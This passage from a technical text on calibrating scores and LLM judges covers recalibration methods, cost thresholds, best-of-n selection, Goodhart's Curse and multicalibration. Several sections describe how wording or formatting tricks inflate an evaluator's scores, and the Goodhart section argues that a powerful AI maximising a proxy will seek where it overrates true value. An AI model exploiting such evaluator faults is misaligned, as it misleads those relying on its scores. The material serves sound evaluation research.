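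Temperature scaling never changes the top class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear method with this property. If Wz + b has the same largest entry as z for every possible z, including the same ties, then the method is equivalent to temperature scaling after the softmax. The proof substitutes simple vectors for z. When all the logits are 0, every class ties, so all the offsets in b must be equal, and equal offsets have no effect on the softmax. Vectors of zeros and ones, in which chosen classes tie, then show that the off-diagonal entries within each column of W are equal. The vector of all ones shows that each diagonal entry exceeds the others in its column by the same amount, β. The output is therefore βz plus a number common to all the classes, which the softmax cancels. Finally, β must be positive, because otherwise the top class would not be preserved.

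The theorem also holds for two classes and explains the result for the biased judge. When B came first, its logit of 0.3 became −0.5 after Platt scaling, and the verdict changed from B to A. No linear method could have corrected the position preference while keeping every verdict.

Many nonlinear methods keep the top class. In *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020) study functions that keep the entire ranking of the classes for each input. They show that a calibration function leaves the top class, the top two, the top three and so on unchanged exactly when it has this property. The simplest such function applies the same increasing function to every logit. Cubing, for instance, turns the logits (2, 1, −1) into (8, 1, −1), which widens the gap between the first two from 1 to 7 but leaves the gap between the last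 two at 2. No single temperature could do this. Rahimi and colleagues use small neural networks to learn more elaborate order-preserving functions. Ensemble temperature scaling, which *CalArena* also covers, takes a weighted average of several simple calibrated predictions. If each prediction comes from a different temperature, they all rank the classes in the same way, and so does their average.

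## What a calibrated score does guarantee

If one of these methods has worked, a fraction s of the inputs with score s are positive. A user who knows only an input's score can then treat that score as the probability that the input is positive, which is enough to make the best decisions the score allows. The user can also pick the highest-scoring of several candidates without overestimating the probability that it is positive, as long as the candidates are independent draws from the distribution on which the evaluator is calibrated.

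### Setting a threshold from costs

Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of treating an input as class i when its true class is j, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. For an input with score s, treating it as positive costs s·c₁₁ + (1 − s)·c₁₀ on average, and treating it as negative costs s·c₀₁ + (1 − s)·c₀₀. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, solves for the point where the two are equal. If mistakes cost more than correct decisions, the user should treat the input as positive when s is at least

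t = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁).

Suppose a company can either release an answer or pay €1 to have a person check it. Releasing a wrong answer costs €8 and releasing a correct one costs nothing. Then c₁₀ = 8, c₁₁ = 0 and c₀₀ = c₀₁ = 1, so the threshold t is 7/8, or 0.875. The hundred-verdict evaluator described earlier gave 50 verdicts a confidence of 0.9, but only 40 of them were correct. If those verdicts were answers, a company that trusted the 0.9 would release all 50 and lose €80 on the ten wrong ones, while checking them all would cost €50. Recalibration lowers 0.9 to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the company would check them.

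No rule that uses only a calibrated score can beat this one, because any other rule picks the more expensive action at some scores. A user who also reads the answers may well do better. The guarantee is also of little use when the score carries little information. If the evaluator always gave 0.67, the company would check every answer.

The threshold can differ from one input to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2 per cent of the value when the payment is legitimate and loses the full value when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8 per cent.

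*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) studies how much a user loses by trusting slightly miscalibrated scores. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most twice the ECE (computed at exact scores, without bins). To see why, suppose the score is p but the true frequency is q. Using p instead of q changes the expected payoff of any action by at most |p − q|. The user may overrate the chosen action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a wrong choice loses at most 2|p − q|, which averages to twice the ECE.

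The loss is often much smaller. In one of Hu and Wu's examples, a forecaster gives a 0.4 chance of rain on half the days, when it rains 20 per cent of the time, and 0.6 on the other half, when it rains 80 per cent of the time. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing by trusting the forecasts, since the corrected ones would lead to the same choices. But suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.3 and getting wet is a loss of 1, which puts the threshold at 0.3. This person carries the umbrella on the 0.4 days and loses 0.3, when leaving it at home would mean an average loss of 0.2. The extra loss averages 0.05 per day over all days. Only exact calibration rules out such extra losses for every user.

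### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-n selection, a user draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the evaluator is calibrated and the candidates are independent, the winner's score is not too high on average, even though an inflated score makes a candidate more likely to win.

Let the candidates have scores S₁, …, Sₙ and outcomes Y₁, …, Yₙ, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Assume that the candidates are independent draws from the distribution on which the evaluator is calibrated, and that the user's choice, candidate I, depends only on the scores. Once all the scores are known, I is known too. Because the draws are independent, the other candidates' scores carry no information about Yᵢ, so

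E[Yᵢ | S₁, …, Sₙ] = E[Yᵢ | Sᵢ] = Sᵢ.

This holds for every i, including the chosen one, so E[Y_I | S₁, …, Sₙ] = S_I. Averaging over the scores gives E[Y_I] = E[S_I], so the winner's score is an unbiased estimate of its chance of being correct. The winners are also calibrated at each score, so 80 per cent of those that win with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Suppose a calibrated evaluator gives 0.8 to half of all candidates and 0.4 to the rest. A random candidate is correct 60 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring of three candidates has a score of 0.8 with probability 7/8, so its average score is 0.75, and it is correct 75 per cent of the time. The proof holds for any number of candidates, n, so searching more of them does no harm in itself.

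This guarantee can fail if the choice depends on anything besides the scores. For example, if long wrong answers tend to get higher scores than they deserve, and a user always picks the longest answer among those scoring 0.8, fewer than 80 per cent of the picks will be correct, even though the evaluator is calibrated.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true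 values move further apart, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007.

This does not contradict the selection result, because the estimates there are unbiased in a different sense. For an option with true value μ and estimate V, Smith and Winkler assume E[V | μ] = μ, which means that the estimates for options worth 0 average 0. Calibration requires E[μ | V] = V, so options estimated at 0.85 must have true values that average 0.85. In the example, those true values average 0, so the estimates are not calibrated.

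Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods. Suppose true values vary normally around 0 with variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. The Bayesian adjustment then halves every estimate. The highest of three raw estimates averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages 0.60. After halving, the estimate also averages 0.60, so there is no disappointment on average. Recalibration serves the same purpose, but learns the correction from labelled examples instead of deriving it from assumptions about the values and the errors.

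In *Goodhart's Curse*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. He argues that a powerful AI system that maximises a proxy U for what people really value, V, will tend to find the places where U is higher than V. In one of his examples, five actions are each worth $10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time.

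Yudkowsky accepts that the Bayesian remedy would work if the assumptions about values and errors were exactly right. He objects that a wide enough search will find any place where they are wrong. He therefore drops the selection result's assumption that candidates come from a distribution on which the scores are calibrated. A more capable system reaches options that the calibration set never contained, and errors there can be large without having shown up in any earlier measurement.

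He also concedes that nobody had worked out exactly when the curse applies. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy and will probably find something very good.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out a related case. They assume that the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that quality has an upper and a lower limit. The result of a very large search then depends on how common extreme errors are:

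- With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches the best possible.
- With Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, it levels off above the average but below the best.
- With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually falls back to the average, because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

If the errors are largest for the worst candidates, as in Yudkowsky's example, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than a random pick. In the heavy-tailed case, expected quality rises with the score up to a point and then falls. A fully calibrated score would therefore rank the candidates with the highest raw scores below some with more moderate ones. A strictly increasing correction such as Platt scaling can't do this because it preserves the ranking, so the same candidate still wins.

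### Calibrated overall but not within a prompt

The selection result assumes independent draws from the whole distribution, but best-of-n normally draws all its candidates for one prompt. For example, half the prompts in a pool might be easy and half hard, with every answer scoring 0.8 or 0.2.

| Prompts | Share of answers scoring 0.8 | Correct among these | Share scoring 0.2 | Correct among these |
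|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 88% | 10% | 20% |
| Hard | 10% | 8% | 90% | 20% |
| All | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The evaluator is perfectly calibrated on the pool, as the last row shows. If a user draws 50 answers for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, almost all the kept answers score 0.8, even on hard prompts. But they are correct only 48 per cent of the time overall, with 88 per cent correct on easy prompts and 8 per cent on hard ones. A random answer to a hard prompt would have been correct 19 per cent of the time.

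The proof fails here because answers to the same prompt are not independent. If 45 of the 50 answers score 0.2, the prompt is probably hard, and the user should put less trust in the five that score 0.8. If each of the 50 answers had come from a different, randomly chosen prompt, the highest-scoring answer would have been correct 80 per cent of the time.

A milder version of the problem has a simple correction. Suppose prompts differ in how often answers are correct, but the scores of correct answers follow the same distribution on every prompt, and so do those of wrong answers. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when only the base rate changes from b to b′. In terms of odds, the rule is

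new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

If half the answers in the pool are correct but only a tenth are correct on a given prompt, a score of 0.8 (odds of 4) should be corrected to 0.31 (odds of 0.44) for that prompt. The correction keeps the order of the answers to a prompt, so best-of-n still picks well, but the winner's original score is far too high. But on the hard prompts in the table, the order itself is wrong. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups of inputs at once, would rule this out if the groups separated easy prompts from hard ones.

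### A small error in the extreme tail

Even if all candidates are independent draws from the calibration distribution, a very small ECE can hide a serious problem for best-of-n. Suppose an evaluator is perfectly calibrated except on one input in 1,000, which is wrong but scores 0.99, and all other inputs score lower. The faulty inputs add 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001, to the ECE. A user who only sets thresholds loses at most about 0.002 per decision, by Hu and Wu's bound.

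If a user draws n candidates, the probability that at least one is such an input is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for n = 10, 9.5 per cent for n = 100 and 63 per cent for n = 1,000. A faulty input is always selected when present, so a user who takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates gets a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 at least 63 per cent of the time.

Gui and colleagues give the general formula. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at quantile u of the scores for a prompt, so that u = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1 per cent. If scores are continuous, the expected quality of the winner is

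V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest scores. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1 per cent. Gui and colleagues prove that if quality lies between 0 and 1, a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The defect therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. ECE always gives the top 1 per cent of scores a weight of 1 per cent, however they will be used.

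Such defects may be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all on programming problems. But 32 answers per prompt give little evidence about what would happen with 1,000. In their simulations, some heavy-tailed errors did no visible harm even at n = 512, although the theory shows that they must do harm once n is large enough.

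### What finite samples can establish

In practice, users have to estimate the calibration error from labelled examples, and rare faults are easy to miss. A set of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the faulty inputs above, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires about 3,000 examples.

The bins used to compute ECE can also hide miscalibration. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and every answer above 0.5 is wrong while every answer below 0.5 is correct. In a single bin from 0.4 to 0.6, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the measured error is 0, but the true gap between score and frequency averages 0.55. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the error, because averaging within a bin lets errors in opposite directions cancel. It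 also proves that for any fixed set of bins and any evaluator with a continuous range of scores, there is a distribution on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

They also found the effect in a real image classifier. They used 20,000 examples to fit Platt scaling, another 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 more to measure the calibration error. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

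Finer bins don't solve the problem. If every example has a different score, fine enough bins hold at most one example each, so the observed frequency in an occupied bin is 0 or 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated predictor whose outputs are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. With one example per bin, its measured ECE is at least 1/3 however large the sample. The paper proves that no measure of calibration error can both limit the losses of every user who acts on the exact scores and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated predictor grows.

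Users can avoid this problem by rounding the scores before acting on them. If the number of steps in the rounding grid grows as the cube root of the sample size (for example, 10 steps for 1,000 examples and 100 for a million), the loss is at most twice the binned ECE. For a calibrated predictor, this bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Bairaktari and colleagues also construct a smoother measure that does so at close to the fastest possible rate.

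Rounding also matters for recalibration itself. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no method that keeps different scores distinct can guarantee, for every evaluator and every distribution, that the calibration error goes to zero as the calibration set grows. The result covers Platt scaling, temperature scaling for two classes and beta calibration. When scores are continuous, hardly any score occurs twice in the calibration set, so without assumptions about how the frequency of positives varies between neighbouring scores, no amount of data can determine that frequency at each score. Platt scaling can still work very well on a given task if the true curve is close to a sigmoid, but the user has to assume that it is.

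Histogram binning does have such a guarantee, because it outputs only a few values, each estimated from many examples. With B bins of roughly equal size and n examples, its error is on the order of √(B/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For ten bins with 1,000 examples each, Gupta and colleagues' bound puts all ten estimates within 0.07 of the truth with 90 per cent probability. With 100 examples in each bin, the margin is 0.34, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantee covers new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input is positive does not, users can reweight the calibration examples, provided they know or can estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

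Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches by fitting a curve as in Platt scaling, grouping its outputs into bins, and returning the average output in each bin. The curve's outputs vary much less within a bin than the labels do, so this method needs far fewer examples than histogram binning. But both methods give inputs in the same bin the same score, so a user who wants the best of n candidates has to break ties some other way.

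### Calibration without knowledge

Gupta and colleagues also show that an evaluator is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts inputs into groups and gives each input a score equal to the share of positives in its group. If all inputs are in one group, this is the constant rule described earlier. If each distinct input has its own group, the score is the best probability anyone could give from the input. Both evaluators are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test alone cannot distinguish them.

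In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the outcome, and updates by the rules of probability. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This applies to any infinite set of days, as long as the decision to include a day uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand. Calibration on every such set is a much stronger property than calibration on the score alone. For example, a forecaster who always gives the share of rainy days so far will usually look calibrated. But if rain tends to follow rain, the forecasts will be too low on days after rain, and checking only those days will reveal this.

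The forecaster's certainty can be misplaced. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no such forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. Suppose that whenever the forecast is x, the actual chance of rain is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x otherwise. The chance of rain is then 0.8 after a forecast of 0.3, and 0.1 after a forecast of 0.9. The forecast never equals the actual chance.

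A forecaster can avoid this by randomising. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather and may know the forecaster's method, but not the result of today's random draw. They prove that the forecaster can get as close to calibrated as desired on any sequence of wet and dry days, without knowing anything about the weather. One later method uses closely spaced forecasts, such as 0.30 and 0.31. If it has rained on more than 30% of the 0.30 days and less than 31% of the 0.31 days, the forecaster picks one of the two at random. Rain then makes calibration worse if the forecast was 0.30 and better if it was 0.31, and a dry day does the reverse. With suitable odds, the expected effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

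*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an even simpler strategy for a weaker test, which checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecast minus outcome, where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The next forecast is 1 if the total is negative, 0 if it is positive, and 0.5 if it is zero. After the first day the total is always 0.5 or −0.5, so after 1,000 days the average forecast differs from the share of rainy days by only 0.0005. The forecaster passes even if it rains every other day starting with the first, which makes every forecast after the first as wrong as it can be.

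Stricter tests do not help much. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that rarely rejects correct forecasts and uses only past forecasts and outcomes. Shmaya extends this kind of result to a very broad class of tests. A test can avoid this problem by requiring more of the forecaster or assuming more about the data. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that ignorant forecasters cannot be sure of passing, but it requires a forecast for every possible history in advance. The test in Sandroni and Shmaya's *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013) needs only the daily forecasts but assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the outcomes carries no information.

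Test sets for learned evaluators usually satisfy this last assumption, since their examples are independent draws from one distribution. An evaluator whose parameters are fixed before the test also can't adjust its scores as outcomes come in, so the randomised strategies are mainly a concern for systems that recalibrate continuously in use. A fixed evaluator can still be calibrated by always giving the base rate.

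In all these results, the forecaster games the calibration test by choosing the forecasts, without changing the weather. Manipulation, as defined earlier, changes the input but not the evaluator. Someone who puts "It is well established that" in front of a wrong answer doesn't need to influence the evaluator's scoring or calibration. If the calibration set contained no answers altered in this way, the evaluator could have passed a calibration test that nobody gamed and still give the altered answer a higher score.

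## Why calibration does not imply invariance

When an answer gains points by opening with "It is well established that", recalibrating the evaluator usually won't make it give the answer the same score with and without the phrase, even if the calibration set includes such answers. Recalibration can bring scores back into line with observed frequencies, but a perfectly calibrated evaluator can still score the two versions differently.

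### Rescaling keeps the difference

Suppose again that a wrong answer scores 0.4 on its own and 0.7 with the phrase in front. The logits are −0.41 and 0.85, a difference of 1.25. Temperature scaling changes this difference to 1.25/T, and Platt scaling with slope a changes it to 1.25a. The Platt offset doesn't affect the difference because it moves both logits by the same amount.

| Recalibration | Answer alone | With the phrase | Gap |
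|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 0.449 | 0.604 | 0.155 |
| Temperature, T = 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.845 | 0.537 |
| Platt, a = 1 and b = −1 | 0.197 | 0.462 | 0.265 |

The gap can shrink or grow, but it never reaches zero, because a strictly increasing function preserves the order of the scores. Best-of-n selection therefore picks the version with the phrase over the plain version in every row of the table.

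The offset in Platt scaling only moves the threshold at which the phrase changes the verdict. Both versions in the Platt row now score below 0.5, which looks like an improvement for someone who accepts answers above 0.5. But a recalibrated score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.73, so the phrase now changes the verdict on any answer whose original score it raises past 0.73.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can make the top-class confidences of two inputs equal at a particular temperature. Their full sets of probabilities still differ, because softmax gives two inputs the same probabilities only if their logits differ by the same constant in every class.

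A recalibration function that is not strictly increasing can close the score gap that rewording creates. For example, isotonic regression might pool all scores from 0.4 to 0.7 into one value, but this would also apply to good answers that deserved a 0.7. If rewording can move answers from any score to any other, only a constant function of the score removes the effect.

Comparisons between two answers are a partial exception. As shown earlier, the offset in Platt scaling can cancel a preference for whichever answer comes first, if that preference is equally strong for every pair.

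### A calibrated evaluator that reads only the box

Half the answers in a pool have their final result in a box, and 80 per cent of those are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. An evaluator assigns scores based only on the box, giving 0.8 to answers that have one and 0.4 to those that don't. These scores match the frequencies exactly, so the evaluator's ECE is 0. It also discriminates somewhat between correct and incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.71.

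Now someone puts a box around every result. No answer becomes more or less correct, but every answer scores 0.8.

| Pool | Mean score | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Every answer boxed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Every answer boxed, evaluator refitted | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |

Suppose a company loses €4 for each wrong answer it releases and pays €1 for each answer it has checked. It should then release answers that score at least 0.75. In the original pool, it releases 50 of every 100 answers, loses €40 on the ten wrong ones and pays €50 to check the rest. The total of €90 is less than the €100 it would cost to check everything. Once every answer has a box, the company releases all 100 and loses €160. Refitting lowers every score to 0.6, so the company has every answer checked. The scores are calibrated again, but they no longer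 distinguish between answers.

The evaluator's 0.8 was accurate for the original pool, where 80 per cent of boxed answers were correct, perhaps because more careful writers tend to use boxes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways in which such an association can arise without one thing causing the other. The two may have a common cause, or the way people collected the data may have favoured certain combinations. In one example, book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful, so a model trained to predict helpfulness learns to score upbeat reviews higher.

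Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else unchanged. Ordinary data doesn't contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a tester can check without them. When the text influences the label and a common cause links the label to Z, an invariant predictor's scores must have the same distribution for every value of Z. When the label influences the text, as a reviewer's star rating influences the review, the distributions must match among texts with the same label. The box evaluator fails both conditions because it gives 0.8 to every boxed answer and 0.4 to every plain one, whether or not the answer is correct. A tester who records which answers have boxes can find this fault without altering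 any answers.

### Calibrated on both versions

A calibration test on the altered answers would also have exposed the box evaluator. More generally, if an evaluator is calibrated on a pool of answers both before and after a change that does not affect their correctness, its mean score equals the share of correct answers both times. That share stays the same, so the change cannot raise the mean score, although it can still raise the scores of particular answers.

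Suppose each answer has two paragraphs whose order doesn't matter. Each paragraph is sound with probability one half, independently of the other. An answer is correct 90 per cent of the time if both paragraphs are sound, 50 per cent if one is, and 10 per cent if neither is. An evaluator reads only the first paragraph and gives the answer 0.7 if that paragraph is sound and 0.3 if it is flawed.

| First paragraph | Second paragraph | Share of answers | Correct | Score | Score after swap |
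|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 25% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sound | Flawed | 25% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Flawed | Sound | 25% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 25% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The evaluator is perfectly calibrated, because answers with a sound first paragraph are correct 70 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent. Swapping the paragraphs in every answer changes half the scores but leaves the evaluator perfectly calibrated. The mean score stays at 0.5 because the increases exactly cancel the decreases.

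Writers who know about the fault will put a sound paragraph first whenever they have one. Three quarters of answers then score 0.7, so the mean score rises to 0.6 while the share of correct answers stays at 0.5. The ECE was 0 for both the original and swapped orders, but is now 0.10.

Refitting helps more here than it did for the boxes. Among answers with the better paragraph first, those scoring 0.7 are correct 63 per cent of the time and those scoring 0.3 are correct 10 per cent of the time. An evaluator refitted to these values still has an AUROC of 0.70, but it is calibrated only if everyone puts the better paragraph first. An honest writer who leaves a flawed paragraph first now gets a score of 0.10, although such answers are correct 30 per cent of the time when nobody chooses the order.

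Veitch and colleagues make the same point about their own conditions, which they call necessary but not sufficient for invariance, partly because invariance concerns individual inputs while the conditions concern distributions. Actual judges do change individual verdicts when the request is reworded. In the *JudgeSense* benchmark (2026), rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks across 25 judges.

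### Invariant but miscalibrated

Invariance does not imply calibration either. Suppose a second evaluator reads both paragraphs and gives a score of 0.99 if both are sound, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.01 if neither is. Swapping the paragraphs never changes its score, and its AUROC of 0.80 is the best achievable from the soundness of the two paragraphs. But its scores of 0.99 and 0.01 are overconfident, and its ECE is 0.045.

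A temperature of about 2.1 fixes this fault by turning the scores into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which are exactly right. The evaluator is still invariant, because any function of an invariant score is invariant. Engineers can therefore calibrate an invariant evaluator without losing the invariance, but they generally cannot make a calibrated evaluator invariant by adjusting its scores.

### Calibration within groups

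Calibration does have some bearing on invariance. The best possible score for an input x, the full conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = x), is calibrated. It is also invariant to any change that leaves this probability the same for every input. When an answer's correctness can be determined from the text alone, as in a mathematical proof, the probability is 0 or 1, and drawing a box around the result does not affect it.

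Even this ideal score can depend on the box when the text leaves doubt about whether the answer is correct. A doctor's answer might refer to records that the evaluator cannot see. If careful doctors use boxes more often, the box is real evidence of correctness until people start adding boxes to gain points. An evaluator that ignored the box would be less accurate on the original pool but less vulnerable to this manipulation.

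Between calibration on the score alone and the full conditional probability lies multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced as a standard of fairness. They describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The scores are calibrated within the community, but its creditworthy members lose out. Multicalibration requires that, for every group S in a chosen collection and every score v,

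P(Y = 1 | score = v, input in S) ≈ v,

with an error of at most a small constant α. The groups may overlap, and there may be a great many of them.

Their algorithm looks for a group and a score level at which the average error exceeds α, shifts the scores there to remove the error, and repeats until it finds no more. Each shift reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must stop. The final predictor is at least as accurate as the original. The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In the simplest version of the analysis, it also grows with the sixth power of 1/α, so halving the permitted error requires 64 times as much data.

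Multicalibration can remove the fault in the two-paragraph case. Suppose one group consists of the answers whose second paragraph is sound. Among answers that score 0.7, those in the group are correct 90 per cent of the time and the rest 50 per cent. Among answers that score 0.3, the figures are 50 and 10 per cent. The corrected scores for the four kinds of answer are therefore 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and they do not depend on the order of the paragraphs.

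But the choice of groups matters. The box evaluator is already calibrated among boxed answers and among plain ones, so adding those two groups changes nothing. Changing the evaluator would require a group related to merit, such as the answers with correct arithmetic.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to LLM judges that compare two answers. It treats a preference for longer answers, for example, as miscalibration among pairs in which one answer is longer than the other. The method, CaLLM, gives the judge's stated confidence and a numerical representation of the difference between the two answers to a multicalibration algorithm, which searches for groups by itself. The paper tests CaLLM on five sets of human or benchmark preferences and measures errors connected with position, length and the judge's own model family. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations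 of data set and bias. It reduced the raw judge's error by a median of about 64 per cent for position, 60 for length and 46 for model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the error that can remain in a group the algorithm was never told about. Part of the bound is the judge's error that the representation does not capture, multiplied by the information about group membership that it does not capture. This part is small if either quantity is small, and telling the algorithm about the group removes it. In the tests, telling the algorithm about the groups reduced the length error by a further 32 per cent on average.

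These are large improvements, but they do not establish invariance. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* describes its notion of bias as distributional, rather than as a test of whether the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped. A judge could be calibrated both when the better model's answer comes first and when it comes second, and still reverse its verdict on many individual pairs, as the two-paragraph evaluator does.

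### Calibration in altered populations

A weighted version of multicalibration replaces all-or-nothing group membership with a weight h(x) for each input, and requires the errors at each score to average to zero under those weights. If h(x) is the ratio of x's frequency in a new population to its frequency in the original one, the evaluator will be calibrated in the new population too, provided that P(Y = 1 | X) stays the same. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends such guarantees so that multicalibration also carries over to the new population.

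For an evaluator that sees only the box, boxing every answer breaks that condition, because the probability of being correct given a box falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, handle such cases by letting the weights depend on the label as well as on the input. In the original pool, correct boxed answers make up 40 per cent of the total and wrong boxed answers 10 per cent. After the change, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, so the weights are 1.5 and 4. Under these weights, the share of correct answers among those scoring 0.8 is

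(0.4 × 1.5) / (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4) = 0.6,

which exposes the overconfidence of 0.2 without anybody having to box an answer. But the tester has to know the weights, and so has to know in advance what people will change and how correctness relates to it.

Wu and colleagues prove that if an evaluator is multicalibrated for the weights of every population in some set, no transformation of its score can reduce its squared error in any of them. Among evaluators that read only the box, only the constant 0.6 is calibrated in both the original and the boxed pool. Wu and colleagues also show that multicalibration can become impossible, because if the weight could be the label itself, an evaluator would have to predict every outcome perfectly.

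A more practical approach is to collect labelled data from several sources, or environments, and require calibration in each. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical classifier used in two hospitals. Among patients to whom it assigns a 0.9 probability of illness, 85 per cent are ill in one hospital and 95 per cent in the other. This suggests that the classifier relies on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks technicians leave on X-rays.

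"On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization" defines a classifier as invariant if each score corresponds to the same frequency of positives in every environment. This is weaker than giving the same score to two versions of an input, but the paper proves that it leads to that stronger property in one setting, a linear classifier whose features are normally distributed within each class. Some of these features are spurious, meaning that their relationship to the label differs between environments. If there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features, and the environments are sufficiently varied, then a classifier calibrated in all of them must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. Changing those features then has no effect on its score.

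The two-paragraph evaluator passed because the pools it was tested on did not meet the variety condition. The original and swapped pools have the same distribution, so they count as one environment. A pool in which writers choose the order is a different environment, and the evaluator is miscalibrated there. An evaluator that gives 0.9 for two sound paragraphs, 0.5 for one and 0.1 for none is calibrated in all three pools.

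Good calibration across the training environments may not ensure invariance when a model has more parameters than training examples. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves this kind of limit for linear classifiers that learn from two environments. In some high-dimensional problems, any method that fits every training example with a positive margin will almost certainly rely so heavily on the spurious feature that the classifier is wrong at least half the time in the worst environment. A method that does not fit the training data perfectly succeeds on the same problems. Engineers therefore need to check calibration on data the model has not seen.

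### Averaging over transformed copies

A more direct way to get invariance is to score every version of an input and take the average. For a set of changes G, the averaged score is

m(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G.

The average over versions is exactly invariant if applying one of the changes to x only rearranges the list of versions. Swapping two answers meets this condition because the list always contains the same two orders. Platt scaling could not correct the unusually strong position effect in the earlier pair. The judge's original probabilities for answer A in that pair were 0.92 in first position and 0.18 in second, and averaging them gives 0.55 in either order.

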